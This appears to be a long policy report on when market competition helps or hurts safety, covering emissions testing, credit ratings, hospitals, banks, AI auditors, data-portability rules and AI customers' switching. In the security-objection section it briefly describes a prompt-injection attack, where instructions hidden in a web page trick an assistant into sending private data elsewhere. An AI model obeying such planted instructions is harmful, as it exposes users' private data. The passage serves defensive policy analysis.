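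*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't attract drivers by charging less. After controlling for each car's model, age and mileage, it found that one more rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by just under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each extra rival, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

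Several details suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and a loyal customer could bring in thousands of dollars of repair work a year. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments, did not have higher pass rates when rivals were nearby. New garages responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. Competition raised pass rates for cars from model year 2000 or earlier but had almost no effect for newer cars, because the rules for the older cars made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes.

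The effect in New York may be small because most garages there already had plenty of competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms can test cars in each local market, and about half the markets have only one. Between 2015 and 2024, the government let more firms into 13 markets. The researchers used license plates to follow individual cars through more than 15 million tests, and compared pass rates at the existing stations before and after a rival arrived.

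After the change, the share of older cars that passed the smog check rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so stations rejected about half as many. Most of the increase came from moving from one firm to two. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where eight to ten firms compete, they found almost no effect, as in New York. A New York garage with no rival within 0.2 miles probably has one a little farther away, so the New York study could not show what happens when a true monopoly ends.

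The Chilean estimates are smaller and noisier without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend. The study also found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent after a new firm entered, which seems large for a change that let through about one older car in twenty.

Two stations passed too many cars even though they should have found it easy to stay honest. The price was set in advance and the number of cars was roughly fixed, so if both were lenient, neither gained customers and both risked losing their licenses. This weakens the argument that a few firms can easily agree on precautions, since each station had only one rival. Barahona and colleagues recommend that firms bid for the right to run a local monopoly. They estimate that the current system makes vehicle emissions 31 percent higher in Santiago, and 19 percent higher elsewhere, than monopolies would.

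Government inspections did not solve the problem. Chile's transport ministry wrote 76,255 reports on visits to stations between 2014 and 2025. The researchers sorted the inspectors' comments into five categories, including missing signs, inadequate cleaning and faulty machines, but none directly covered passing a car that should have failed. Even frequent inspections may do little if they don't check for the behavior that competition encourages.

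### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely companies are to repay their bonds. The company usually pays for the rating, while investors use it for free. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare industries.

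Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the difference in bonds' yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings. When its share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

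Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature, so investors learn slowly whether a rating was accurate. Agencies pay for careful work now in the hope of future business, and they can expect less of that business if they have to share the market with another firm.

This finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relationship between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency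 to inflate ratings to win business.

Becker and Milbourn also cite two markets where competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, previously the only agency rating them. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly and whose short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong.

### Hospitals

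England's National Health Service (NHS) has introduced competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. The main studies measure hospital quality by the share of heart attack patients who die. Ambulances usually take these patients to the nearest hospital, so hospitals can't easily improve their figures by attracting healthier patients.

In the 1990s, local health authorities negotiated with hospitals over price and had little information about quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) tracked heart attack deaths from 1991 to 1999 and measured competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive. Death rates were higher in more competitive areas, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. The published version also found that competition reduced waiting times. Hospitals may have moved resources from emergency care to cutting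 waits because buyers could judge waiting times more easily than the quality of emergency care.

From 2006, a reform let patients choose between several hospitals. The government paid a fixed price for each procedure and published more information about waiting times and quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) studied 433,325 heart attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. Before the reform, death rates had fallen at similar speeds in more and less competitive areas. Afterwards, they fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas where competition was one standard deviation higher. The average death rate was 13.8 percent.

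*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals before and after the same reform. A 10 percent lower Herfindahl–Hirschman index was associated with a 2.5 percent lower heart attack death rate, or about a third of a percentage point, with no increase in spending. In the raw data, less concentrated markets had higher death rates before the reform and lower ones afterwards. Changing the rules of competition thus seems to have reversed competition's effect on death rates.

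Fixed prices stop hospitals from cutting quality to lower their prices, but they encourage better care only if treating another patient is profitable. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements after the reform and made patients wait longer. They think the fixed prices probably caused larger losses on these operations, so hospitals had little reason to attract more of these patients.

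Other researchers doubt how much the English studies prove. Bevan and Skellern (2011) questioned whether the evidence justified plans to extend competition in the NHS. *Does hospital competition reduce rates of patient harm in the English NHS?* (Whitehouse and Schiraldi, 2019) concluded that competition benefits patients. The Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) argued that the analysis could not support that conclusion. In the United States, a study led by Harvard Medical School scientists found that care at recently acquired hospitals stayed the same or got worse. This is at least evidence against the idea that large hospital groups use their greater resources to improve quality.

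### Banks

The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition makes banks take more risks. A bank that expects high future profits has a lot to lose by failing. For example, a gamble might earn a bank an extra $10 million but carry a 20 percent chance of bankruptcy. If the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, the gamble has an expected cost of $20 million and isn't worth taking. If competition reduces those profits to $30 million, the expected cost falls to $6 million and the gamble becomes worthwhile for the owners. Deposit insurance makes the problem worse, because insured depositors have little reason to leave a risky bank. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower risk premiums on large uninsured deposits.

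John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that concentration can also increase risk, because banks with market power charge more for loans. Borrowers who owe more interest need higher returns, so they choose riskier projects and default more often. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo later modeled this effect together with another: lower interest rates also reduce banks' income from borrowers who repay. In their model, adding banks can first reduce the risk of bank failure and then increase it.

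Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine studied banking crises in 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Crises were less common in countries with more concentrated banking systems, and also in countries with fewer regulatory restrictions on competition. These findings are compatible because a market can have a few large banks and still be open to new ones. They suggest that market shares alone are a poor measure of the competitive pressure firms face.

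Keeley's argument applies to AI developers only if an accident would threaten their future profits. A profitable developer might then be more careful than a struggling one, but high profits would do little to prevent harms that the developer never has to pay for. Boyd and De Nicoló's argument may apply better to the supply chain. If a dominant chipmaker or cloud provider charged developers and other businesses high prices, they might save money by testing less. The comparison with banks is limited because AI developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance, and regulators don't require them to hold capital against accidents.

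### What makes competition help or hurt

Competition pushes suppliers to provide what the people choosing them want and can see. Whether that improves safety depends on who chooses the supplier and who gets hurt.

| Market | Who chooses the supplier | What they can easily judge | Who bears the harm | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The driver, who also pays | Whether the car passes | Mostly other people | More false passes |
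| Corporate bond ratings | The company, which also pays | Its own rating | Investors | Less accurate ratings, though disputed |
| Stock analysis | Investors, who pay indirectly | Short-term forecasts | Investors | Better analysis |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Health authorities | Prices and waiting times | Patients | More heart attack deaths but shorter waits |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients and their doctors | Waiting times and some quality data | Patients | Fewer heart attack deaths but worse hip and knee care |

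Good information and fixed prices are not enough to make competition improve safety. Drivers knew whether their cars had passed, but they wanted a pass even when the car was polluting. Fixed prices encouraged English hospitals to compete on quality but New York garages to compete on leniency, because drivers saw that as better service.

The table doesn't cover what happens once misconduct becomes known. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which firms that faced more competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. After engaging in misconduct, firms did significantly worse in the product market only if they faced competition. This is good evidence that customers who can leave make suppliers more accountable, provided the misconduct becomes known and customers object to it.

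### AI developers

Competition should improve the qualities of AI models that customers notice and care about, such as whether a coding assistant produces working software. For hidden problems, such as rare security flaws, the AI market looks more like English hospitals in the 1990s, because developers compete on price and customers have limited information about safety. Published safety tests could make the market more like the hospital system after 2006. However, AI customers can run their own tests before choosing a model, which heart attack patients could not do with hospitals.

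Safeguards against misuse are more like emissions tests, because they mainly protect people other than the customer. This is probably where competition is most likely to make AI less safe. But safeguards also block some harmless requests, and competition can reduce these refusals, whereas passing a car that should fail has no such benefit. Investigators may also be able to trace an attack to a particular model, while tracing smog to one badly tested car is almost impossible.

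The Chilean results suggest that cutting the number of frontier developers from four to three, or even to two, would do little to protect safeguards, because most of the harm appeared when a second firm entered. The simple contest model of an AI race has the same pattern. Even a monopoly might not work as well in AI as it did in Chile. Drivers there cannot legally skip the test, but an AI user who dislikes a developer's safeguards may be able to download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

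Developers could also respond to new rivals by specializing. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to entry by targeting a niche. For example, an AI developer could focus on hospitals or banks that will pay for extra testing. That would protect those customers, but users looking for a permissive model would still go to other developers.

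### AI auditors

Independent auditors can test models before release, but if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same incentives as a New York garage. The pressure could be even greater, because a garage that fails a car risks losing one customer out of many, whereas an auditor whose only clients are four frontier developers of equal size would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left. Concentration among developers could therefore make auditors less independent, even if there are many auditors.

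Barahona and colleagues suggest that, as an alternative to monopoly, the government could assign each driver to a testing station and charge a tax for switching. A similar approach could work for AI. A public body could assign auditors to AI developers and pay the auditors from a common fund, so that an auditor would not lose business by reporting a serious problem. The New York results suggest that tests that are harder to manipulate would also help, and that new auditors may need the closest supervision.

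A single auditor would be riskier for AI than for cars. An emissions test follows a standard procedure, so a second honest garage should reach the same result as the first. AI auditors have to search for unknown flaws, and a second team may find flaws the first one missed. Having several auditors would therefore make sense, as long as developers can't choose which ones test their models or hide unfavorable results. Corporate bond ratings already work partly this way, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds publicly issued in the United States, even when the company refuses to pay for a rating.

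## Portability mandates and digital markets rules

Number portability covered one identifier in one industry. Since 2018, the EU and the UK have also required companies to make it easier to leave, or work around, banks, phone software, social networks and cloud providers. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before AI assistants became popular, but some apply to AI, and their results suggest what an AI portability rule would need.

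### The right to data portability in privacy law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. It lets people obtain, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to an organization. They can also ask the organization to send the data directly to another, where this is technically feasible. The organization normally has one month to respond. The right covers data that an organization processes by automated means under a contract or with the person's consent. It applies to organizations of any size, from a local gym to Google.

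The phrase "technically feasible" weakens the right considerably. Companies don't have to build connections to each other or accept the data that a new customer brings. For *The right to data portability in practice* (2019), Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson tested the right by sending 230 requests. The data came back in many file formats, not all of which met the law's requirements, and some organizations confused portability with other privacy rights.

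Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services in *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021). The most popular services offered fuller exports than the less popular ones, although the researchers had expected large companies to release as little data as possible. A large company may have little to fear from exporting data that its rivals cannot import. In its 2020 review of the GDPR, the European Commission concluded that people were not yet using the right to data portability to its full potential.

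The GDPR's right to data portability, which covers data a user has "provided", also applies to AI assistants. European privacy regulators interpret "provided" data to include what a company observes about someone's use of a service, but not what it infers from those observations. A user can therefore take their conversations to another assistant, but perhaps not the profile the first assistant built from them. That profile may be a large part of why the assistant is hard to leave.

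### Open banking

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that only about 3 percent of personal customers changed banks each year. It ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other authorized firms and make payments through those firms. The banks had to fund a separate body to write one technical standard for these connections, and they had to start using the standard by January 2018. Five of the nine missed the deadline, and the CMA gave them formal directions with new dates.

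To connect a budgeting app, a customer chooses their bank from a list. The bank's app opens, the customer approves the connection, and the bank starts sending data to the budgeting app without anyone downloading a file. At first, customers had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep the connection, and app makers complained that many never did. In 2022 the UK's financial regulator let customers confirm the connection in the budgeting app instead.

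Open banking had about one million users in January 2020, two years after its launch. According to the body that runs the standard, the number passed 10 million in July 2024 and 15 million a year later. These counts probably include some people more than once, because one customer can connect accounts at several banks.

In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Tania Babina and colleagues identified 49 countries with open banking policies and found that investment in financial technology startups rose after governments adopted them. British data showed that open banking helped consumers get financial advice and credit, and helped small businesses borrow from new lenders. The international comparison is weaker evidence, because governments may be more likely to adopt these policies where startups are already thriving. In the paper's economic model, when lenders use the data to set prices,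 customers who look expensive to serve or who refuse to share their data can end up paying more.

Most open banking users kept their bank account and added another firm's service, which is closer to multi-homing than to switching. The user numbers are therefore good evidence that people will share data when it's easy, but not that banks treat customers better for fear of losing them.

### The Digital Markets Act

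The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission designates. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either is worth at least €75 billion or has EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion a year. The service must also belong to a category on the law's list, such as search engines, operating systems or cloud computing. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

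By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. They had been subject to the main duties for about two years. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) gives early results for each duty.

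| Duty | Services it binds | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Give users, and firms they authorize, free and continuous access to their data | All 23 | Thousands of users; about 40 outside firms connected |
| Offer choice screens and make defaults easy to change | Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's operating systems, plus some browsers and Google Search | Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France |
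| Let outside developers use the same device features as the gatekeeper | The same operating systems | Apple released solutions for 22 requests, Microsoft released seven solutions, and Google released none in response to requests |
| Exchange messages with rival services that ask to connect | WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger | Two startups connected to WhatsApp |
| Allow other app stores | The same operating systems | At least five outside stores opened on Apple devices |

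"Thousands of users" is a tiny number for services this large. Even 45,000 people would be only one in a thousand users of a service with 45 million. The tools have improved. Google now lets an outside firm make a single request and then receive new data every day, week or month. Apple and Google are also building a way to move messages, photos and passwords between iPhones and Android phones, and released a test version in December 2025. This could matter more than the earlier tools because people would use it when they are already changing phones.

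The figures for choice screens come from browser makers and measure their own growth, not their market share. Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250 percent increase in new users, and Opera reported that its number of new EU users on iPhones grew by 164 percent. A browser that went from 1 percent of iPhone users to 2 percent would double its user base, even if nearly all other users kept the browser they had.

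*Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Francesco Decarolis and colleagues, directly measures market shares after earlier orders weakened Google's default position on Android phones. Google's share fell much more in Russia, where Yandex was already a strong rival, than in Europe. This fits the estimate from the American search experiment that a choice screen would move only about one user in a hundred to Bing. A choice screen can't do much for competition if users don't know or like the alternatives.

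Users do respond to some screens, however. The DMA requires gatekeepers to ask permission before combining someone's personal data across services. For some gatekeepers, more than 45 percent of users refuse, and in some cases up to 90 percent. Refusing takes one tap and users can be fairly sure what they want, whereas moving to another service means finding one and learning how it works.

The design of the process can matter as much as the right itself. Epic Games, which runs an app store that competes with Apple's, found that 65 percent of people who started to install it on an iPhone gave up. After Apple simplified the steps in July 2025, during a Commission investigation, that share fell to 25 percent. Epic is in a long legal fight with Apple and has an interest in showing that the old process was obstructive, but a change this large is hard to explain otherwise.

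Connecting services has been slower. Meta published its terms for connecting to WhatsApp in March 2024, and the first two outside services, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched 20 months later. Meta doesn't have to support voice and video calls with outside services until September 2027.

The Commission concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and didn't need revising. It enforces the law it was assessing, and many of the businesses and consumer groups it consulted wanted faster and firmer enforcement. Two of seven non-compliance investigations had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta. A third had closed after Apple redesigned its browser choice screen and made defaults easier to change, and the other four were still open.

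Opening one platform can also strengthen another. Google removed some links to its own services from search results to give comparison sites more room. Small hotels and restaurants then reported that their web traffic or direct sales had fallen by 20 to 30 percent. Trade associations complained that businesses had become more dependent on comparison sites, some of which belong to gatekeepers. Number portability may have had a similar side effect in Hong Kong by helping the largest network grow.

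### Leaving a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has a chapter on switching between cloud services, including rented servers and software that runs in the cloud. The chapter binds providers of all sizes, with exceptions for some custom-built services. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

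Providers can currently charge departing customers no more than the cost of the switch. From January 12, 2027, they can't charge for it at all, even for transferring data out of their systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the chapter's rules for custom-made services and smaller providers under older contracts, but keep the ban on switching charges. In December 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) still advised cloud customers to prepare for the January date.

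Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for data transfers in early 2024, almost three years before the ban on such charges. AT&T likewise cut its prices before toll-free numbers became portable. A rule with a fixed date can evidently change suppliers' behavior before it takes effect.

But data transfer charges may be only a small part of the cost of leaving. Rebuilding and testing software probably costs much more, and the Data Act does little to reduce that work.

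The ban also does less for customers who use two clouds at once, because providers can still charge them the cost of transferring data between the two. This limits the ban's value for resilience, since a right to switch is little help during an outage if the move takes weeks.

The UK began with a market investigation, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed in July 2025. The CMA found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority announced strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*, the investigation also indicated that Microsoft's licensing terms could make its software more expensive on rival clouds than on Azure, its own cloud.

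The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", as PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft* explains. This status is the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation, but the CMA writes separate rules for each company instead of applying a fixed list. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to prioritize investigations into whether the companies should have this status. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, called the decision surprising and asked whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers.

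AWS and Microsoft instead announced changes of their own to give customers more choice. In October, after reviewing their progress, the CMA said that further action was possible, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked cloud developers about the systems that control who can access which data and programs, and about Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many servers. Both could matter more than fees, because a company that has built its security around one cloud's access controls has to redo that work when it leaves.

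The CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026 and proposed strategic market status for it in October. More than one million British businesses and public bodies use the products, according to Salvador's *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) that the proposal covers five activities and that the CMA's plan for possible rules includes cloud licensing, interoperability and AI features. The CMA must make its final decision by February 13, 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

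### How far the rules reach AI

None of the 23 services that the DMA covered in April 2026 was an AI assistant or a cloud service. The law listed cloud computing from the start as a type of service it could cover, but the large providers said they didn't meet the numerical thresholds. Those thresholds suit services whose individual users can be counted, and it is hard to say who the "end users" of a rented server are.

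In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate AWS and Azure anyway. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that it should, because they are important gateways between businesses and their customers (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the decision would come in November, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026). The decision was still pending in early December, when Pritchard cited a Reuters report that the EU would go ahead with the designation.

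Under the DMA, cloud providers designated as gatekeepers could not use their business customers' private data to compete with them. This would give Anthropic and OpenAI a legal protection beyond their contracts, since both rent much of their computing power from companies that also develop AI models. The duties would start six months after designation. The Commission is separately investigating whether the DMA's current duties suit cloud services, and Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* notes that the Commission has signaled possible "targeted changes".

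It is less clear whether the DMA covers AI assistants. Its list includes virtual assistants, a category lawmakers created with products like Siri and Alexa in mind. ChatGPT probably has enough users to qualify, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature alone in 2025. In April 2026 the Commission was still considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, or whether the law needs a new category for them. Some of the groups it consulted wanted portability to cover chat histories and even model parameters. The gatekeepers and their allies replied that the AI market was already highly competitive and that it was too early to intervene.

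The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies more easily to AI when a gatekeeper builds the AI into a service that the law already covers. Microsoft had to let users assign the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to another company's assistant. In January 2026 the European Commission started to define how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as Gemini has. It also opened proceedings on how Google must share search data with competitors, possibly including chatbots that search the web. The Commission has used ordinary antitrust law for conduct that the DMA doesn't cover, for example to investigate Meta's decision to bar other AI providers from WhatsApp.

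Google has to open Android to rival assistants, but a developer that offers only an assistant has no DMA duties, however many people use it. The UK makes a similar distinction. When the CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025, it included the AI answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant. The CMA has since imposed three requirements on Google's search business and is consulting on a fourth, on user choice, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*.

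*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Even if the three had equal shares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be above 2,350, well past the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and others also compete. To offer an agent, a company needs access to a model, high-quality data and enough computing power to run it.

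The Autorité's more important finding may be that some agents are turning into platforms. People increasingly start from these agents when they go online, and reach other companies' services without leaving them. Businesses would depend on such an agent to reach customers, as they do on the search engines and app stores that the DMA was designed for. The Autorité tested how two agents recommend products and cite their sources, but agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France. Its opinion is only advisory.

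### The security objection

Apple is the most prominent critic of forced interoperability. It argues that when the law makes it open iPhone features to other companies, it can no longer protect the data that passes through them. In a December 2024 paper, Apple wrote that Meta had made 15 requests for access and that granting them all could let Meta's apps read a user's messages and emails and see their calls. Apple later said that the list of Wi-Fi networks a phone has joined could reveal that its owner had visited a hospital or a court. It has also withheld or delayed some features in the EU, so European users miss those features or wait longer for them even if nobody misuses their data.

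Other gatekeepers raised similar concerns in the Commission's consultation. They said interoperability is expensive, can harm customers and creates security and privacy risks. Some also thought regulators overestimate demand for it.

The European Commission replies that the DMA already lets gatekeepers take security measures if these are strictly necessary and proportionate, and that companies receiving personal data remain bound by the GDPR. It also expects new joint guidance with privacy regulators to stop gatekeepers from using "fallacious privacy and security arguments" to avoid complying.

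There is evidence for both positions. The best-known example of the danger is Cambridge Analytica. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users' friends, and a quiz app that a few hundred thousand people installed gathered data on up to 87 million. No law had forced Facebook to allow this, but the case shows how one badly designed connection can expose the data of people who never agreed to share it. Google has also reported finding over 50 times more malicious software in apps from the open internet than in its own store. But Google has a commercial interest in that comparison, and the open internet is a much lower standard than a rival app store that checks its apps.

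Open banking is the best example of how a portability mandate can improve security. Before it began, budgeting apps often asked customers for their bank passwords and logged in as them, which gave the apps full control of the account. Open banking let customers share specific data with authorized firms without revealing a password. People who badly want to connect two services may find a way whether or not it is safe, so a well-designed official connection can reduce risk. But criminals will also use an official process if its identity checks are weak, as port-out fraud shows.

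The DMA's record isn't enough to settle the question yet. Only about 40 outside firms have connected to the portability tools, and the tools have only thousands of users, so criminals have had little to gain by attacking them. The risk could grow quickly if the tools became popular.

AI agents strengthen Apple's argument in one respect. A rival assistant may need to read the screen and act inside other apps, which is deeper access than the notifications a rival smartwatch may need. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that trick the assistant into sending private data elsewhere. Gemini can have the same weakness, so keeping rivals out doesn't remove the problem, but every additional assistant with deep access gives attackers another possible way in. The gatekeeper's assistant and its rivals should probably face the same security tests, with someone other than the gatekeeper deciding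 who passes.

### Why some mandates worked better than others

Three of these rules give people a right to share or move their personal data, but they differ in design and in how much people use them.

| | GDPR portability | UK open banking | DMA portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | None | One for all nine banks | Each gatekeeper has its own |
| Main enforcer | National privacy regulators, among many other tasks | The CMA, with a dedicated body | The Commission |
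| Time allowed | One month | Almost immediate | Continuous access |
| What the user does | Requests a file and finds a service that accepts it | Approves the connection in the bank's app | Authorizes an outside firm, or downloads a file |
| Use | Well below its potential | About 1 million users after two years, 15 million after seven and a half | Thousands of users after two years |

The clearest difference between open banking and DMA portability is that open banking has a common standard. Both have an active enforcer and provide data quickly. But a budgeting app could connect to all nine banks in roughly the same way, while a firm that wants data from seven gatekeepers has to build and maintain several different connections. That makes it less worthwhile to offer a service that uses the data, and without such services users have no reason to share it. Demand also matters, since many people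 wanted to see all their bank accounts in one place, but it's less obvious what they would do with a record of their Instagram "likes".

The evidence is strongest for short deadlines. In the European phone market, prices fell only in countries where networks had to move numbers within five days. There is also good evidence for reducing user effort. Epic's installations more than doubled when Apple removed some steps, and British regulators dropped the 90-day login after complaints that apps were losing customers because of it. An enforcer was involved in both cases. The companies that stood to lose probably would not have simplified the process unprompted, since banks missed their first deadline even with a regulator watching.

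Concentration makes portability mandates easier to enforce. The CMA had to supervise nine banks and the European Commission supervises seven gatekeepers, whereas privacy regulators have to enforce the GDPR against millions of organizations. An AI portability rule could start with the three companies that dominate the market for agents. It could require a common format for conversations, saved preferences and the facts an assistant has stored about its user, and let an assistant the user switches to request this data with the user's approval. Part of the groundwork already exists, since OpenAI and Google have adopted the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data.

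Such a rule would mainly help individuals, because a common data format does little to reduce the work of adapting and testing a business's AI deployment. The Data Act gives business customers a right to the data they put into a cloud service and the data the service produces for them, but not to the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. A business could therefore take the examples it used to fine-tune a model to another provider, but probably not the fine-tuned model itself.

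## How easily AI customers switch: usage data and surveys

How hard it is to leave an AI supplier depends on what it supplies. A person can open another chatbot in a minute, a software company may need weeks to move to another model, and hardly any businesses leave their cloud provider. Market shares don't measure these differences, so Aoki (2026) proposes in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* that competition authorities track switching as well.

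### Moving between models

The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Its data show how customers behave when switching models is technically easy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these data with records of how companies used models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft and one for Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

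The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. An earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), found that use of a new model typically settles within weeks. A 2026 follow-up by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, which uses only OpenRouter data, again reports frequent turnover among models and their developers.

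This turnover overstates how willing customers are to leave a developer. Customers seem to adopt new models quickly, but mostly to replace an older model from the same developer or to do additional work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's models were barely affected. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share within a week, helped by coding apps that offered it for free, yet use of the other leading models stayed on trend. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events could have influenced the results.

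On Azure, the share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those companies still did over 90 percent of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation. Azure's main closed models at the time came from OpenAI, so many of these companies were probably using models from the same supplier.

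Customers respond to prices, but not very strongly. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one of them charges 1 percent more, its usage falls by 1.1 percent. That is a weak response for a nearly identical product, and OpenRouter's automatic routing may account for part of that response. In a New York University student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) compares groups of different models, such as one developer's flagships, and estimates that a 1 percent higher price reduces a group's usage by about 0.8 percent.

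If Lisk's figure is right, developers could increase their revenue by raising prices. They may be keeping prices low to grow faster, or the estimate may be too low, since it rises to 1.1 percent under a different assumption about market size. A more robust result is that customers substitute about 15 times as strongly between two closed models, or between two open ones, as between a closed model and an open one.

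That divide may have weakened since Lisk's data ended in February 2026. Taboga (2026) estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Use of those models still nearly tripled, because total traffic grew almost eightfold. Their share therefore probably fell mostly because new work went to other models, rather than because existing work left the closed ones. Some customers did leave, including the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

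### Prompts and testing

OpenRouter makes it easy to send a request to a different model, but customers still have to make their products work with it. *State of AI* (2026) reports that switching can become costly "both technically and behaviorally". OpenRouter helped write that study and benefits when customers use many models, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

A company can copy its prompts in seconds, but *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* explains that models differ in how instructions should be laid out, how much text they can accept and how reliably they produce output in a fixed format. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on another without changing them. On a 400-question reasoning test, accuracy was on average 1.4 percent lower than with the second model's ordinary prompt.

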